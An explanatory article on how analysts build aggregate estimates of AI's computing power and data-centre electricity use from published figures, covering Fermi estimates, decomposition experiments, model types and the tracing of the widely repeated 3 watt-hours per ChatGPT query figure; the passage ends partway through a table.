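# Combining published measurements into aggregate estimates for AI policy

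## What an aggregate estimate is and why AI policy uses them

An aggregate estimate is a total or an average that someone has calculated from several published figures rather than measured directly. Most of the large numbers in public debate about artificial intelligence are aggregate estimates. Nobody meters the total electricity used by the world's data centres, so *Data Centre Energy Use*, by the energy analysts Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), estimates it at 300 to 380 terawatt-hours for 2023, based on a review of more than 100 earlier publications and an analysis of company data from 60 of the largest operators. There is also no register of the world's AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates their number from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and the press, as it explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

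Governments rely on aggregate estimates for four totals: how much computing power exists, how much electricity it uses, how often AI causes harm, and what AI adds to the economy. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition, but the published figures are hard to combine because they differ in unit, scope, date and quality.

### Fermi estimates

The simplest aggregate estimate is a Fermi estimate, which splits an unknown quantity into a few factors that can be roughly estimated and combines them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who, according to the University of Houston's *Back of an Envelope*, asked his students in Chicago to estimate how many piano tuners worked in the city without using a phone book. Suppose the city has three million people, with an average of 2.5 per household, that one household in twenty owns a piano, that each piano needs one tuning a year, and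 that a tuner does 1,000 tunings a year. That makes 1.2 million households, 60,000 pianos and 60 tuners. None of the factors is exact, but their errors partly cancel unless they all push the result in the same direction.

Fermi's best-known estimate was of the strength of the first nuclear test, Trinity, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. He stood about ten miles away. When the blast wave arrived some 40 seconds after the explosion, he dropped small pieces of paper from about six feet, and the blast carried them about 2½ metres. He estimated from this that the explosion was equivalent to ten thousand tons of TNT, as he wrote in *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*.

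Fermi left no record of the calculation, but Katz (2021) reconstructed a plausible one in *Fermi at Trinity*. The distance the scraps of paper moved and the length of the pressure pulse give the speed of the moving air, about 3.4 metres per second. That speed gives the energy still travelling in the blast wave at ten miles, about 1.5 kilotons. Much of a bomb's energy goes into heat and radiation, so the last step is to divide by the share that remains in the wave at that distance. A formula in a 1944 Los Alamos report puts the share at about 0.15, which gives a total of 10 kilotons. An early machine calculation put it near 0.016, which would have given about 90 kilotons from the same observations.

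*A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) gives a re-measured yield of 24.8 ± 2 kilotons, against an earlier official value of 21. Fermi's estimate was therefore low by a factor of about two and a half, well within a factor of ten. Katz considers the estimate a lower bound, and good enough for declaring the test a success. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon, 2026) reports 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons, based on radioactivity in the glass that the explosion made out of desert sand. This figure is close to Fermi's but doesn't confirm it, because it covers only the plutonium core, and Norman and colleagues still take 21 kilotons as the total.

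The method spread through teaching. A commenter on the physics blog Backreaction (2011) traces the name "Fermi questions" to a 1963 letter of that title by the physicist Philip Morrison in the *American Journal of Physics*. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025) reports that the Science Olympiad gives such questions full points when the answer is in the same order of magnitude as the reference. Economists use the method too. According to the broadcaster KQED, World Bank staff used it to estimate the cost of a possible flu pandemic.

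### A toy example

Suppose people send chatbots one billion queries a day and each query uses 0.3 watt-hours of electricity. Both figures are illustrative. Multiplying them gives 0.3 gigawatt-hours a day, or about 110 gigawatt-hours (0.11 terawatt-hours) a year.

The equation here is queries per day × energy per query × days per year. The inputs are the published or assumed numbers that enter the calculation, in this case the two assumed figures for queries per day and energy per query. The units have to cancel, so queries per day times watt-hours per query gives watt-hours per day. Confusing megawatt-hours with gigawatt-hours, or gigawatt-hours with terawatt-hours, changes the result by a factor of a thousand but leaves the digits the same, so the error is easy to miss.

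The system boundary is the line between what a measurement counts and what it leaves out. If 0.3 watt-hours covers the chip alone, and the rest of the server and the cooling add half as much again, the yearly total rises from 0.11 to 0.16 terawatt-hours with the same usage. The toy estimate also leaves out image and video generation, AI inside other products, and building the models, which can together use more electricity than everything the estimate counts. Studies that Kamiya and Coroamă reviewed put AI's electricity use in data centres at 10 to 50 terawatt-hours in 2023, so even the lowest figure is about ninety times the toy result. The toy estimate covers only text queries, so a headline that called it "AI's electricity use" would be wrong even if both inputs were perfect.

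The last step is to calculate a range. If the number of daily queries could be anywhere between half a billion and two billion, and the energy per query between 0.1 and 1 watt-hour, the total could be between 0.02 and 0.73 terawatt-hours a year. This range is wider than necessary, because both inputs will rarely be at the same extreme together, but reporting it is still more honest than reporting only 0.11 terawatt-hours.

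### Terms used throughout

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once, which is what neural networks require. The usual unit for comparing these chips is the H100-equivalent, which is the rated computing speed of one Nvidia H100. When Epoch AI launched its sales database, it estimated that all the AI chips sold up to then totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Developers use the chips for training, the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers from data, and for inference, which is running the finished model, for instance to answer a query.

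A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure an amount of computing work, as kilometres measure distance, and FLOP per second measures speed. "FLOPS" can stand for either, so readers have to check which one a source means. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second does about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day if it never idles. In practice, chips run below their rated speed, so a calculation from ratings alone gives an upper limit.

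Electricity units are named the opposite way, with the watt measuring a rate and the watt-hour an amount. The toy example's 0.3 gigawatt-hours a day corresponds to a steady draw of 12.5 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated that the chips in its database would together draw over 10 gigawatts, excluding server and building overheads. A 10-gigawatt load running continuously for a year uses about 88 terawatt-hours. Grid planners need both quantities because power lines and generators have to meet the highest draw, while fuel use and emissions depend on the total used over the year.

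The median is the middle value of a list, and the mean is the sum divided by the count. The two can differ widely when a few values are very large. If five queries use 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 4 watt-hours, the median is 0.3 but the mean is 1.0, because one long request uses four times as much as the other four together. Only the mean gives the right total when multiplied by the number of queries. If the 0.3 in the toy example were a median from a list like this one, the true total would be more than three times the estimate.

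A 90% interval is a range that the person making the estimate believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Over many estimates, about one in ten of a well-calibrated person's 90% intervals should miss the true value. Many published ranges instead show the lowest and highest results in the literature, or a model's results under different assumptions, without giving a probability that the true value lies inside.

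### Present, projection and conditional

An estimate of the present or recent past, such as Kamiya and Coroamă's 300 to 380 terawatt-hours for 2023, describes something that someone could in principle have measured. A projection concerns the future and adds assumptions about growth. Data can support it, but no one can check it until the period it covers has passed. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory project in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that US data centres will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. They base this on planned shipments of equipment and a model of how much electricity each device uses.

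A conditional estimate describes what would follow if something else were true, without claiming that it is true. "If half of all firms adopt AI and each becomes 2% more productive, output rises by 1%" is a conditional estimate (with invented numbers, and firms of equal size). Epoch AI's 10 gigawatts is also conditional, because it is the power the chips would draw if all of them were running. Conditional estimates are useful for planning, but people tend to leave out the condition when they repeat the number, which makes it look like a forecast.

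Comparing different kinds of figures makes the literature look more inconsistent than it is. Kamiya and Coroamă note that figures for data-centre energy use in 2020 range from around 200 to 1,200 terawatt-hours. The studies they cite for the low end were published in 2020 and 2024, while the one they cite for the high end is a projection from 2015. Much of the gap is therefore between a projection and retrospective estimates.

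### Why nobody has measured the totals

Companies hold the best data and publish little of it. They treat most details of their data centres' energy use as proprietary, according to *Wired* reporting cited by the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group. The figures they do publish often don't separate data centres from the rest of the business. Kamiya and Coroamă's analysis puts the four largest data-centre operators' total use in 2023 at over 110 terawatt-hours, but the two analysts had to estimate the data centres' share, at around 80%. Researchers have filled such gaps with commercial market data, which outsiders cannot easily check. In *Sources of data center energy estimates*, Mytton examined 258 estimates published between 2007 and 2021 and found that they relied heavily on private data from the market researcher IDC and the network-equipment maker Cisco.

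The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's statistical agency for energy, acknowledges that no existing source comprehensively measures energy use at data centres, as Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports. In March 2026 EIA began three voluntary pilot studies and identified 196 companies to ask, each about at least one site, according to its press release that month. EIA's administrator told Senator Elizabeth Warren in an April 2026 letter that the pilot data would not count as official statistics and that a mandatory national survey would follow. On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed that survey, an annual form for every US data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, with about 1,400 respondents. EIA plans to run it in 2027 but did not specify in its notice whether companies will have to answer. Even if every company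 answered, the survey would cover only the US and would include data centres of every kind, so analysts would still have to estimate AI's share.

Definitions are also unsettled. In its letter, EIA describes its definition of a data-centre facility as broad, covering a dedicated building, or part of one, that mainly houses servers and related equipment. In December 2025, IEA 4E (2025), an intergovernmental programme on efficient equipment, was still calling for standardised data formats and for operators to report the energy use of computing equipment separately from that of the building around it. The choice of definition has a large effect on totals. A Harvard-led team put the electricity use of 403 US "hyperscale" sites, the very large ones, at 82 terawatt-hours for the twelve months from May 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25*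 (2026). Kamiya and Coroamă's range for all US data centres in 2023 is 120 to 195 terawatt-hours. The two results are compatible because the first covers only hyperscale sites, but a reader could easily miss this. The summary line of Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon's power use to 23%* (2026) gives the 82 terawatt-hours for "403 U.S. data centers", without the word "hyperscale".

Better reporting could replace much of the estimation for electricity and chips. It would help less with harm, because people may not notice an incident or may not connect it with AI. AI's economic effect cannot be observed even with perfect records, because it is the difference between the actual economy and what the economy would have been without AI.

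### The decisions that rest on them

Estimates of computing power are relevant to laws that impose duties on models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, and to export controls on fast AI chips. An official needs an estimate of developers' computing power to know how many of them a threshold would cover, and an estimate of another country's computing power to know how far export controls have held it back.

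Utilities and regulators use electricity totals to plan the grid. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) points out that they have to prepare for AI's demand while national reporting remains incomplete. Building too little leads to shortages, while other customers may have to pay for capacity built for data centres that never open. The US Department of Energy raised this cost problem in a filing about PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. It argued that continuously tracking delayed, reduced and cancelled projects could help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible (quoted in Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

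Legislators who write incident-reporting laws have to choose which events a developer must report, and they can use an estimate of how often those events happen to predict how many reports the receiving agency will get. A finance ministry that forecasts tax revenue or budgets for retraining has to make assumptions about AI's effect on output and jobs.

How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on the decision it informs. A legislator deciding whether an agency should expect dozens of incident reports a year or tens of thousands can tolerate an error of a factor of two. A grid planner can tolerate much less error. The highest share in the Berkeley Lab scenarios for 2030 is only 1.6 times the lowest, but the difference is more than 300 terawatt-hours a year, about the output of 35 one-gigawatt power stations running continuously.

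## Choosing the equation

To estimate a total that nobody has measured, an analyst writes an equation that connects it to quantities people know something about. The equation can be a product, such as queries per day times energy per query, or a sum, such as North America plus Europe plus Asia. Most working estimates combine the two, for example by multiplying the number of servers in each class by the power each one draws, then adding up the classes. Almost any total can be calculated with several different equations, and the choice determines which published figures the analyst needs and which mistakes are possible.

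### What makes a good split

Each factor should be something that someone has observed or knows roughly. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) chose factors that people have fairly good general information about, made them about equally important to the answer, and kept the arithmetic simple. They also relied on percentages, which cannot fall outside 0 to 100. To estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, they asked for the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of camera-owning families with a Polaroid, the number of packs each Polaroid owner used in a year, and the share of the film that was colour.

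The parts of a sum must not overlap. For example, an analyst might add the electricity reported by cloud companies to that reported by colocation firms, which rent out space and power in their data centres. If a cloud company rents space from a colocation firm, both may report the same electricity, and the sum would then count it twice.

The parts also have to cover everything being estimated. An estimate fails to do this if it counts only a single year's new equipment instead of all the equipment in use. Kamiya and Coroamă think the International Energy Agency probably made this mistake in 2024, when it projected that AI would use 90 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026. The agency drew on a 2023 paper by de Vries, which estimated how much electricity use each year's new chips would add, not the total for all installed chips.

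Finally, the factors should depend little on one another. In an invented example, 90 chatbot users each send one short query a day at 0.2 watt-hours, and ten users each send 20 long queries a day at 1 watt-hour per query, for a daily total of 218 watt-hours. An analyst who has only averages per user would multiply 100 users by 2.9 queries per user by 0.28 watt-hours per query and get 81 watt-hours. This is too low by a factor of 2.7 because the users who send more queries also send more demanding ones. Calculating the totals for light and heavy users separately and then adding them fixes the problem.

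Errors in two factors can be related even when the factors are not, for instance if both inputs come from a company that tends to overstate its size. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) point out in *Judgmental Decomposition* that if two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

### Three types of model

Kamiya and Coroamă sort estimates of data-centre electricity into three main types, plus mixtures of them and a few rarer methods. A *bottom-up model* multiplies counts of equipment by a value per unit and sums the results:

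electricity = sum over server classes (number of servers × average power × hours) + storage + networking + cooling and other overheads

Van Heddeghem and colleagues used an equation of this kind in 2014, with three classes of server, and estimated 270 terawatt-hours for 2012. The equation breaks down the total, so a policymaker can ask what would happen if servers became 10% more efficient. But the modeller needs figures for shipments, lifetimes and power draw, many of which are expensive or proprietary. The estimate will be wrong if equipment is missing from the count or if the value per unit comes from atypical machines. Kamiya and Coroamă warn that servers have become more varied with AI, which makes it riskier to apply figures from some data centres to others.

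*Aggregated totals*, which much of the literature calls "top-down", start from what companies or countries report. Kamiya and Coroamă's company-based estimate for 2023 is an example:

1. The 60 operators used about 320 terawatt-hours company-wide, of which the two analysts attributed about 200 to data centres.
2. They assumed that these companies make up 70–90% of the hyperscale and colocation markets. Dividing 200 by those shares gives roughly 220 to 285.
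3. They added 71 for data centres that other businesses run for themselves, a 2018 figure that they assumed had not changed, and 10 to 20 for the remaining types.

The sum is about 300 to 380 terawatt-hours. The scaling-up and the additions account for between a third and a half of it, and the 60 companies account for the rest. The 200 terawatt-hours for those companies is partly a guess, and data centres' share of a company's electricity varies widely. In 2023 it was 67% at Apple and 98% at Meta. It is also hard to tell from aggregated totals why electricity use is rising, so they are a poor basis for projections.

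*Proxy extrapolation* starts from a total for one year and assumes that it will grow in step with something easier to track. For data centres the proxy has often been internet traffic:

future electricity = electricity in the base year × growth in traffic × change in electricity per unit of traffic

The method needs only three numbers and anyone can update it, but its projection doesn't account for the machines that would use the power. Kamiya and Coroamă, who graded studies partly by type of model, generally gave this type the lowest grades. A projection based on planned equipment shipments, such as Berkeley Lab's for US data centres, is instead a bottom-up model extended into the future.

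### When a proxy stops working

Mytton's *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates* reports that internet traffic grew almost 20-fold in the decade to about 2021. Data-centre electricity use grew by only about 6% between 2010 and 2018. The periods don't match exactly, but the figures imply that electricity use per unit of traffic fell by a factor of nearly 20. A modeller who expected electricity use per unit to halve would have projected a tenfold rise in total use. Andrae and Edler's 2015 projection, examined later, relied on traffic to estimate electricity use.

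The physical link between traffic and electricity use was always weak. Servers use electricity to compute and to store data, and Kamiya and Coroamă consider computation unrelated to traffic and storage only vaguely related. Network traffic rose during the 2020 lockdowns as people worked from home, but Mytton notes that several large telecoms companies reported no proportional rise in energy use.

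After 2018, efficiency gains no longer made up for growing demand, and data-centre electricity use rose by 50–80% in five years. Extending the earlier trend of 0.7% a year would have predicted a rise of less than 4%. Extrapolation could therefore produce large errors in both directions within about a decade.

Mytton accepts extrapolation where very few variables affect growth, and for simple scenarios that inform broad decisions. A useful check is to plot the ratio of the target to the proxy over past years. If the ratio has changed a lot, the projection depends mostly on a guess about how the ratio will change next.

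### Experiments on splitting

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether people estimate better when they split a problem into parts. They gave 151 students at the Wharton School up to five questions, including the number of families in the United States and the number of postcards that Philadelphia schools had sent in for a radio contest. In each class, about half the students answered directly and the rest estimated the parts. The researchers scored each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller, so a perfect answer scores 1. If the truth is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both score 5.

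The split version did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. It made little difference to estimates of the number of families, where the median error was already a factor of 1.3 or 1.4. For pounds of tobacco produced, the median error fell from a factor of 103 to 2.1 in one group, from 18 to 7.4 in another, and from 9.0 to 5.7 in the third. However, the students were given the splits. In a small side test, 11 students who made their own did worse than 11 who were given one, although the difference was not significant.

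MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting a question helps only with large and uncertain numbers. They recruited 280 people through the University of Oregon's daily newspaper, randomly assigned them to direct or split questions, and collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems. The table gives the average factor by which answers differed from the true value, calculated as a geometric mean because that suits ratios.

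| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error factor, direct | Error factor, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
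| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat a year, world | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities but worsened them for three of the four small ones. Three of the gains (area, accidents and wheat) were statistically significant on their own. Splitting did so badly on the question about Argentine immigrants because people found each part as hard to estimate as the answer, and the errors in the parts were related. The middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 10 when people estimated directly and about 140 when they split the question. For wheat, the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, and splitting shrank the span from a factor of about 2,000 to about 8.

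MacGregor and Armstrong found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 1988 experiment by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic. For six large quantities where people's guesses differed widely, splitting the problem cut the median error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five smaller quantities where guesses roughly agreed, it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. These results suggest splitting a problem only when the total is both very uncertain and extreme and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Otherwise, it is better to estimate the total directly.

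The definition of "extreme" is shakier. MacGregor and Armstrong first set it at more than seven digits, then changed it to seven or more after looking at the earlier studies. The number of digits also depends on the unit. For example, the world's data centres use a few hundred terawatt-hours a year, which is a few hundred billion kilowatt-hours. Still, people do seem to check very large numbers less carefully. The 1975 paper originally gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the error.

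Later work mostly supports splitting a problem into parts, with smaller effects. A checklist in *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016) lists 17 comparisons, and errors fell by an average of 35% across nine of them. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026) put 240 people into chatroom groups of four. They told half the groups to split each problem and the other half to combine their initial guesses. The groups that split had modestly lower errors, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = 0.04). In a further experiment, they told all 160 participants to split each problem, and those who worked in groups improved more on their first guesses than those who worked alone.

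The participants in all these experiments were guessing from general knowledge. An analyst estimating AI totals can look up figures such as the number of servers shipped, so the gains may not be the same size. In both cases, the parts need to be easier to estimate than the whole.

### More factors, more errors

Critics object that every extra factor can introduce error. Lawrence and colleagues (2006), quoted in *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, note that splitting an estimate into parts can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar or more complex than the whole, or when people tire from making so many judgements. Critics also worry about bias, because an analyst who wants a high estimate can raise each of four factors by 25%, which more than doubles their product without any single change looking outrageous.

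The same article cites several writers who argue that multiplying the probabilities of many stages reliably underestimates the chance of an event. This can happen if the estimator forgets that success at one stage makes the next more likely, or leaves out other routes to the same outcome. There is little direct evidence on this. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which business students gave more accurate probabilities on 32 general-knowledge questions when they split the judgement into parts, but the questions did not involve long chains of future events.

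Splitting a total into factors at least shows readers which factor to dispute. Estimating the total again with a different equation is a stronger check. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a guide to the method, recommends applying several splits to the same problem and reconciling the results. Comparing estimates from several methods is called *triangulation*. It works best when the methods share no inputs, because a bias common to all of them will not show up as a disagreement.

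Kamiya and Coroamă used three methods to estimate data centres' electricity use in 2023. The highly rated global studies averaged 335 terawatt-hours, a sum of regional estimates came to 360, and a company-based calculation gave 340. The close agreement is reassuring, but the methods are not fully independent. The company-based calculation includes 71 terawatt-hours from a bottom-up model by Masanet and colleagues, and some of the global studies build on the same model or on company reports.

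A second equation can test whether a projection is plausible. Kamiya and Coroamă converted AI's electricity use into spending on chips. One hundred terawatt-hours a year is an average of 11.4 gigawatts, enough to run 11.4 million chips that draw 1,000 watts each. At $30,000 a chip, they would cost about $340 billion. Projections of 700 to 900 terawatt-hours for 2030 would therefore require more than $2 trillion of chips, which Kamiya and Coroamă considered unrealistic in early 2025. They assumed that every chip runs at full power all the time, which makes their estimate of the required spending too low. But they also left out the electricity used by cooling and the rest of the server, which makes it too high. If cooling and the rest of the server add 50% to the chips' electricity use, the chip cost per 100 terawatt-hours falls to about $230 billion. Whether the projections are realistic also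 depends on how much investors end up spending.

When two equations give different results, the analyst still has to find out why. Two early estimates of the electricity needed to send a gigabyte across the internet, 136 and 0.0064 kilowatt-hours, differ by a factor of about 20,000. Coroamă traced roughly a factor of ten to efficiency gains in the seven years between them. The remaining factor of about 2,000 came from different system boundaries and assumptions, and from the two methods' opposite biases, which made the top-down estimate too high and the bottom-up one too low.

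## Finding and selecting the source studies

After choosing an equation, an analyst needs a published figure for each factor in it. Often-cited quantities may have dozens of published figures, many of them copies of one another. Careful selection has five steps: searching widely, applying written inclusion rules, tracing each figure to its original measurement, grading the studies, and checking whether they share data.

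### Search and inclusion rules

A search of academic databases would miss much of the literature on AI and data centres. Kamiya and Coroamă found key studies in conference proceedings, agency reports, company sustainability reports and white papers. Only nine of the global estimates they reviewed appeared in peer-reviewed articles. Nearly half of the publications they collected were published in January 2024 or later. They don't list their search terms, so another team could not repeat the search exactly.

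Analysts should write their inclusion rules before they look at the results, so that they can't drop a study because its answer is unwelcome. Mytton and Ashtine accepted English-language publications that calculated an original estimate for all the data centres in a region or the world and showed their method and sources. They excluded a 2016 paper by Rong and colleagues because it only restated estimates from 2007 and 2011. Requiring original estimates prevents a figure from being counted again each time someone repeats it.

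Different selection rules lead to different sets of studies. Mytton and Ashtine required a clear method and left out a study that gave only carbon emissions. Kamiya and Coroamă converted emissions back into electricity and kept studies without a clear method in a separate, ungraded category. Rules about scope can also change the estimate directly. Kamiya and Coroamă excluded cryptocurrency mining, which lowers the International Energy Agency's 2022 figure from 460 terawatt-hours to 350.

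### Tracing a figure: 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT query

The best-known figure for AI's electricity use does not trace back to any measurement of ChatGPT. The figure is about 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT query, ten times as much as a Google search.

The chain begins in January 2009 with a dispute about web search. Alex Wissner-Gross had calculated that a typical search produces 7 grams of carbon dioxide. Google (2009) replied on its blog that each search uses minimal energy. Urs Hölzle, its senior vice president of operations, put the amount at 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, or 0.3 watt-hours, in a passage quoted in eWeek's *Green-minded Google Gets Red-faced Over Search Energy Consumption Claims*. That figure included the energy servers used to process the query and to do earlier work such as building the search index.

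Hölzle's figure of 0.2 grams of carbon dioxide was a thirty-fifth of Wissner-Gross's. Willison (2009), in *Leo Hickman on the carbon cost of Googling*, attributed the gap to the system boundary, because Wissner-Gross appeared to have included Google's spare capacity, while Google counted only the servers that handled the query. Outsiders could not settle the matter, because Google did not then publish its total energy use or number of servers, as the trade publication Computing reported.

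The factor of ten came 14 years later, in February 2023, when John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. He was talking about money, and a ratio of costs equals a ratio of energy only if electricity makes up the same share of the cost in both cases, which nobody had shown. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) add in *Misinformation by Omission* that Hennessy had no first-hand knowledge of ChatGPT's costs, because he had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which supplied its computing power.

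In *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (October 2023), de Vries multiplied the search figure of 0.3 watt-hours by Hennessy's factor of 10 to get 3 watt-hours. He wrote cautiously that Hennessy's remark "suggests" approximately 3 watt-hours. But the search figure was already out of date, because Google had since moved to search methods built on neural networks.

De Vries also gave a second calculation that seemed to confirm the first. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers to answer 195 million requests a day. From this he derived:

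3,617 servers × 6.5 kilowatts × 24 hours ≈ 564 megawatt-hours a day

564 megawatt-hours ÷ 195 million requests ≈ 2.9 watt-hours per request

Nobody had metered these servers either. SemiAnalysis estimated how many servers ChatGPT would need from an assumed workload, which, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, was 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 2,000 of output per query. That much output is about 1,500 words, far longer than a usual answer. De Vries wrote "at most" 2.9 watt-hours because the 6.5 kilowatts is a server's maximum power. The two results are within 4% of each other, but this is mostly luck, because each depends on a guess that could be several times too high or too low.

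Only one of the per-request figures in de Vries's paper came from a running system. BLOOM, an openly available language model, used 914 kilowatt-hours for 230,768 requests, or 3.96 watt-hours each. Epoch AI points out that BLOOM ran on a research cluster with little traffic and, unlike commercial services, did not process requests in batches. De Vries's figures for a Google Search with AI in every result were 6.9 to 8.9 watt-hours. He described them as in line with BLOOM's, although they are about twice as high.

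Journalists then repeated the 3 watt-hours without the caveats. Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and examined 100 articles published by 11 April 2025. The figure, or its "ten times a Google search" form, appeared in 53 of them. Another 22 gave other precise numbers, which they think probably came from the same figure. They report that these 75 articles mentioned no uncertainty and often no source, and that only five of the 100 called for caution. Articles found with that one search phrase may not represent press coverage as a whole. Still, an analyst who took the number of mentions as a sign of reliability would have counted 53 articles as separate sources for an estimate that came from a single multiplication.

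AI systems have also repeated the figure. When the trade magazine VideoAge International asked the answer engine Perplexity how much energy AI uses, Perplexity answered 2.9 watt-hours per query, ten times as much as a Google search. Newer figures for typical text queries are about a tenth of Perplexity's. For example, *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (Ritchie, 2025) reports 0.24 watt-hours for Google's Gemini.

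Tracing a figure to its original source can be tedious, but the record is short. For each figure, the analyst notes who produced it, when, for which system and boundary, and whether they measured, modelled or assumed it. If the original source is a spoken remark, the figure is an assumption and needs a wide range. Tracing also catches misreadings, such as the International Energy Agency's probable misuse of de Vries's figures. Kamiya and Coroamă found the same mistake in a 2024 article in *Nature*.

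### What the older estimates rest on

Mytton and Ashtine did this kind of tracing for a whole field. The 258 estimates they reviewed came from 46 publications. They listed the sources behind each publication's figures for servers, storage, networks, buildings and the market, which gave 676 entries. The number of distinct documents is smaller, because a source used for both servers and storage counts twice.

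Only 31% of the sources were peer-reviewed, while 38% were reports, some of them self-published. When Mytton and Ashtine checked in February 2022, 11% of the sources had broken web links, and another 10% had citations too vague to identify the document. Readers therefore could not check about a fifth of the sources, although Mytton and Ashtine did not look for other copies, so some of those with broken links may be available elsewhere.

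They also found that 65% of the sources dated from 2015 or earlier and concluded that most publications cite outdated material. The percentage alone doesn't show this, because the publications go back to 2007, and a source from 2010 was recent for a study written in 2011. A better measure would be the number of years between each publication and its sources.

The reliance on IDC and Cisco has the most serious consequences for aggregate estimates. Twenty of the 46 publications (43%) cited IDC, mostly for the number of servers shipped or in use, and 14 (30%) cited Cisco, mostly for internet traffic. These percentages are shares of publications, but the review's summary makes them easy to misread as shares of sources. IDC sells its data, and its licence terms limit what researchers can republish. Cisco put its reports online but now redirects most of the old links to its latest edition. As a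 result, other researchers usually can't rerun the original calculations. Mytton and Ashtine acknowledge that the modellers often had no alternative.

### Why estimates that share a source do not confirm one another

Mytton and Ashtine give an example of hidden overlap between studies. A 2018 study by Malmodin and Lundén cites a 2016 study by Shehabi and colleagues, which cites the 2014 study by Van Heddeghem and colleagues. All three also cite IDC directly. If their totals agree, it may be partly because they started from the same server counts.

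Suppose the world has 50 million servers but the standard database lists only 40 million. Three teams multiply the 40 million by their estimates of a server's yearly electricity use, which are 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 megawatt-hours, and get totals of 156, 160 and 164 terawatt-hours. The totals differ by only 5%, but if the true use per server is 4.0 megawatt-hours, the true total is 200 terawatt-hours and all three are about a fifth too low. They agree because the teams used the same server count and similar estimates of electricity use per server, so their agreement is not evidence that the count is right.

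The effect on an average can be calculated. If each of *n* estimates has a typical error (standard deviation) of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

If four estimates each have an error of 20%, their average has an error of 10% if the errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 20% if they are identical (ρ = 1). With ρ = 0.5, the average has an error of 16%, and adding more studies of the same kind would never bring it below 14%.

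Shared assumptions have the same effect as shared data. In 2013, Corcoran and Andrae built scenarios that assume energy use follows network traffic. Andrae and Edler adapted these scenarios in 2015, and the Shift Project, a French think tank, used their method in 2019. Kamiya and Coroamă list a 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues that also builds on Andrae and Edler. If the assumption about traffic is wrong, all of these projections are wrong.

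An analyst can deal with this by mapping which studies cite which, grouping those that use the same main dataset or model, and counting each group once. Mytton and Ashtine traced only the sources that each publication cited directly, so the real dependence on IDC is probably greater than 43%.

### Grading the studies

Kamiya and Coroamă graded each study of data-centre electricity on a six-point scale from "low" to "very high". They considered the type of model, the quality and age of the data, and how well the modellers had filled the gaps. They graded independently, then discussed their differences until they agreed. No global study received "very high", because comprehensive official data don't exist.

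Kamiya and Coroamă had planned a fixed scoring scheme but gave it up because the studies were too varied. They concluded that rigid criteria would give an illusion of certainty, and they illustrate the problem with two studies that use the same bottom-up approach. Hintemann and Hinterholzer covered virtually every data centre in Germany, about 5% of the world's. Malmodin and colleagues collected data from operators with, by their own estimate, about half of the world's data centres. Both teams then extrapolated to the whole world. The larger sample probably makes the extrapolation more reliable, but certainly not ten times more, and its data are less precise because companies define their system boundaries differently.

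The table gives their results for global electricity use in 2023. Where a study had no figure for that year, they interpolated or extrapolated one from other years.

| Grade | Studies | Estimates | Average of base cases (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 17 | 1,013 |
| Low-medium | 5 | 12 | 387 |
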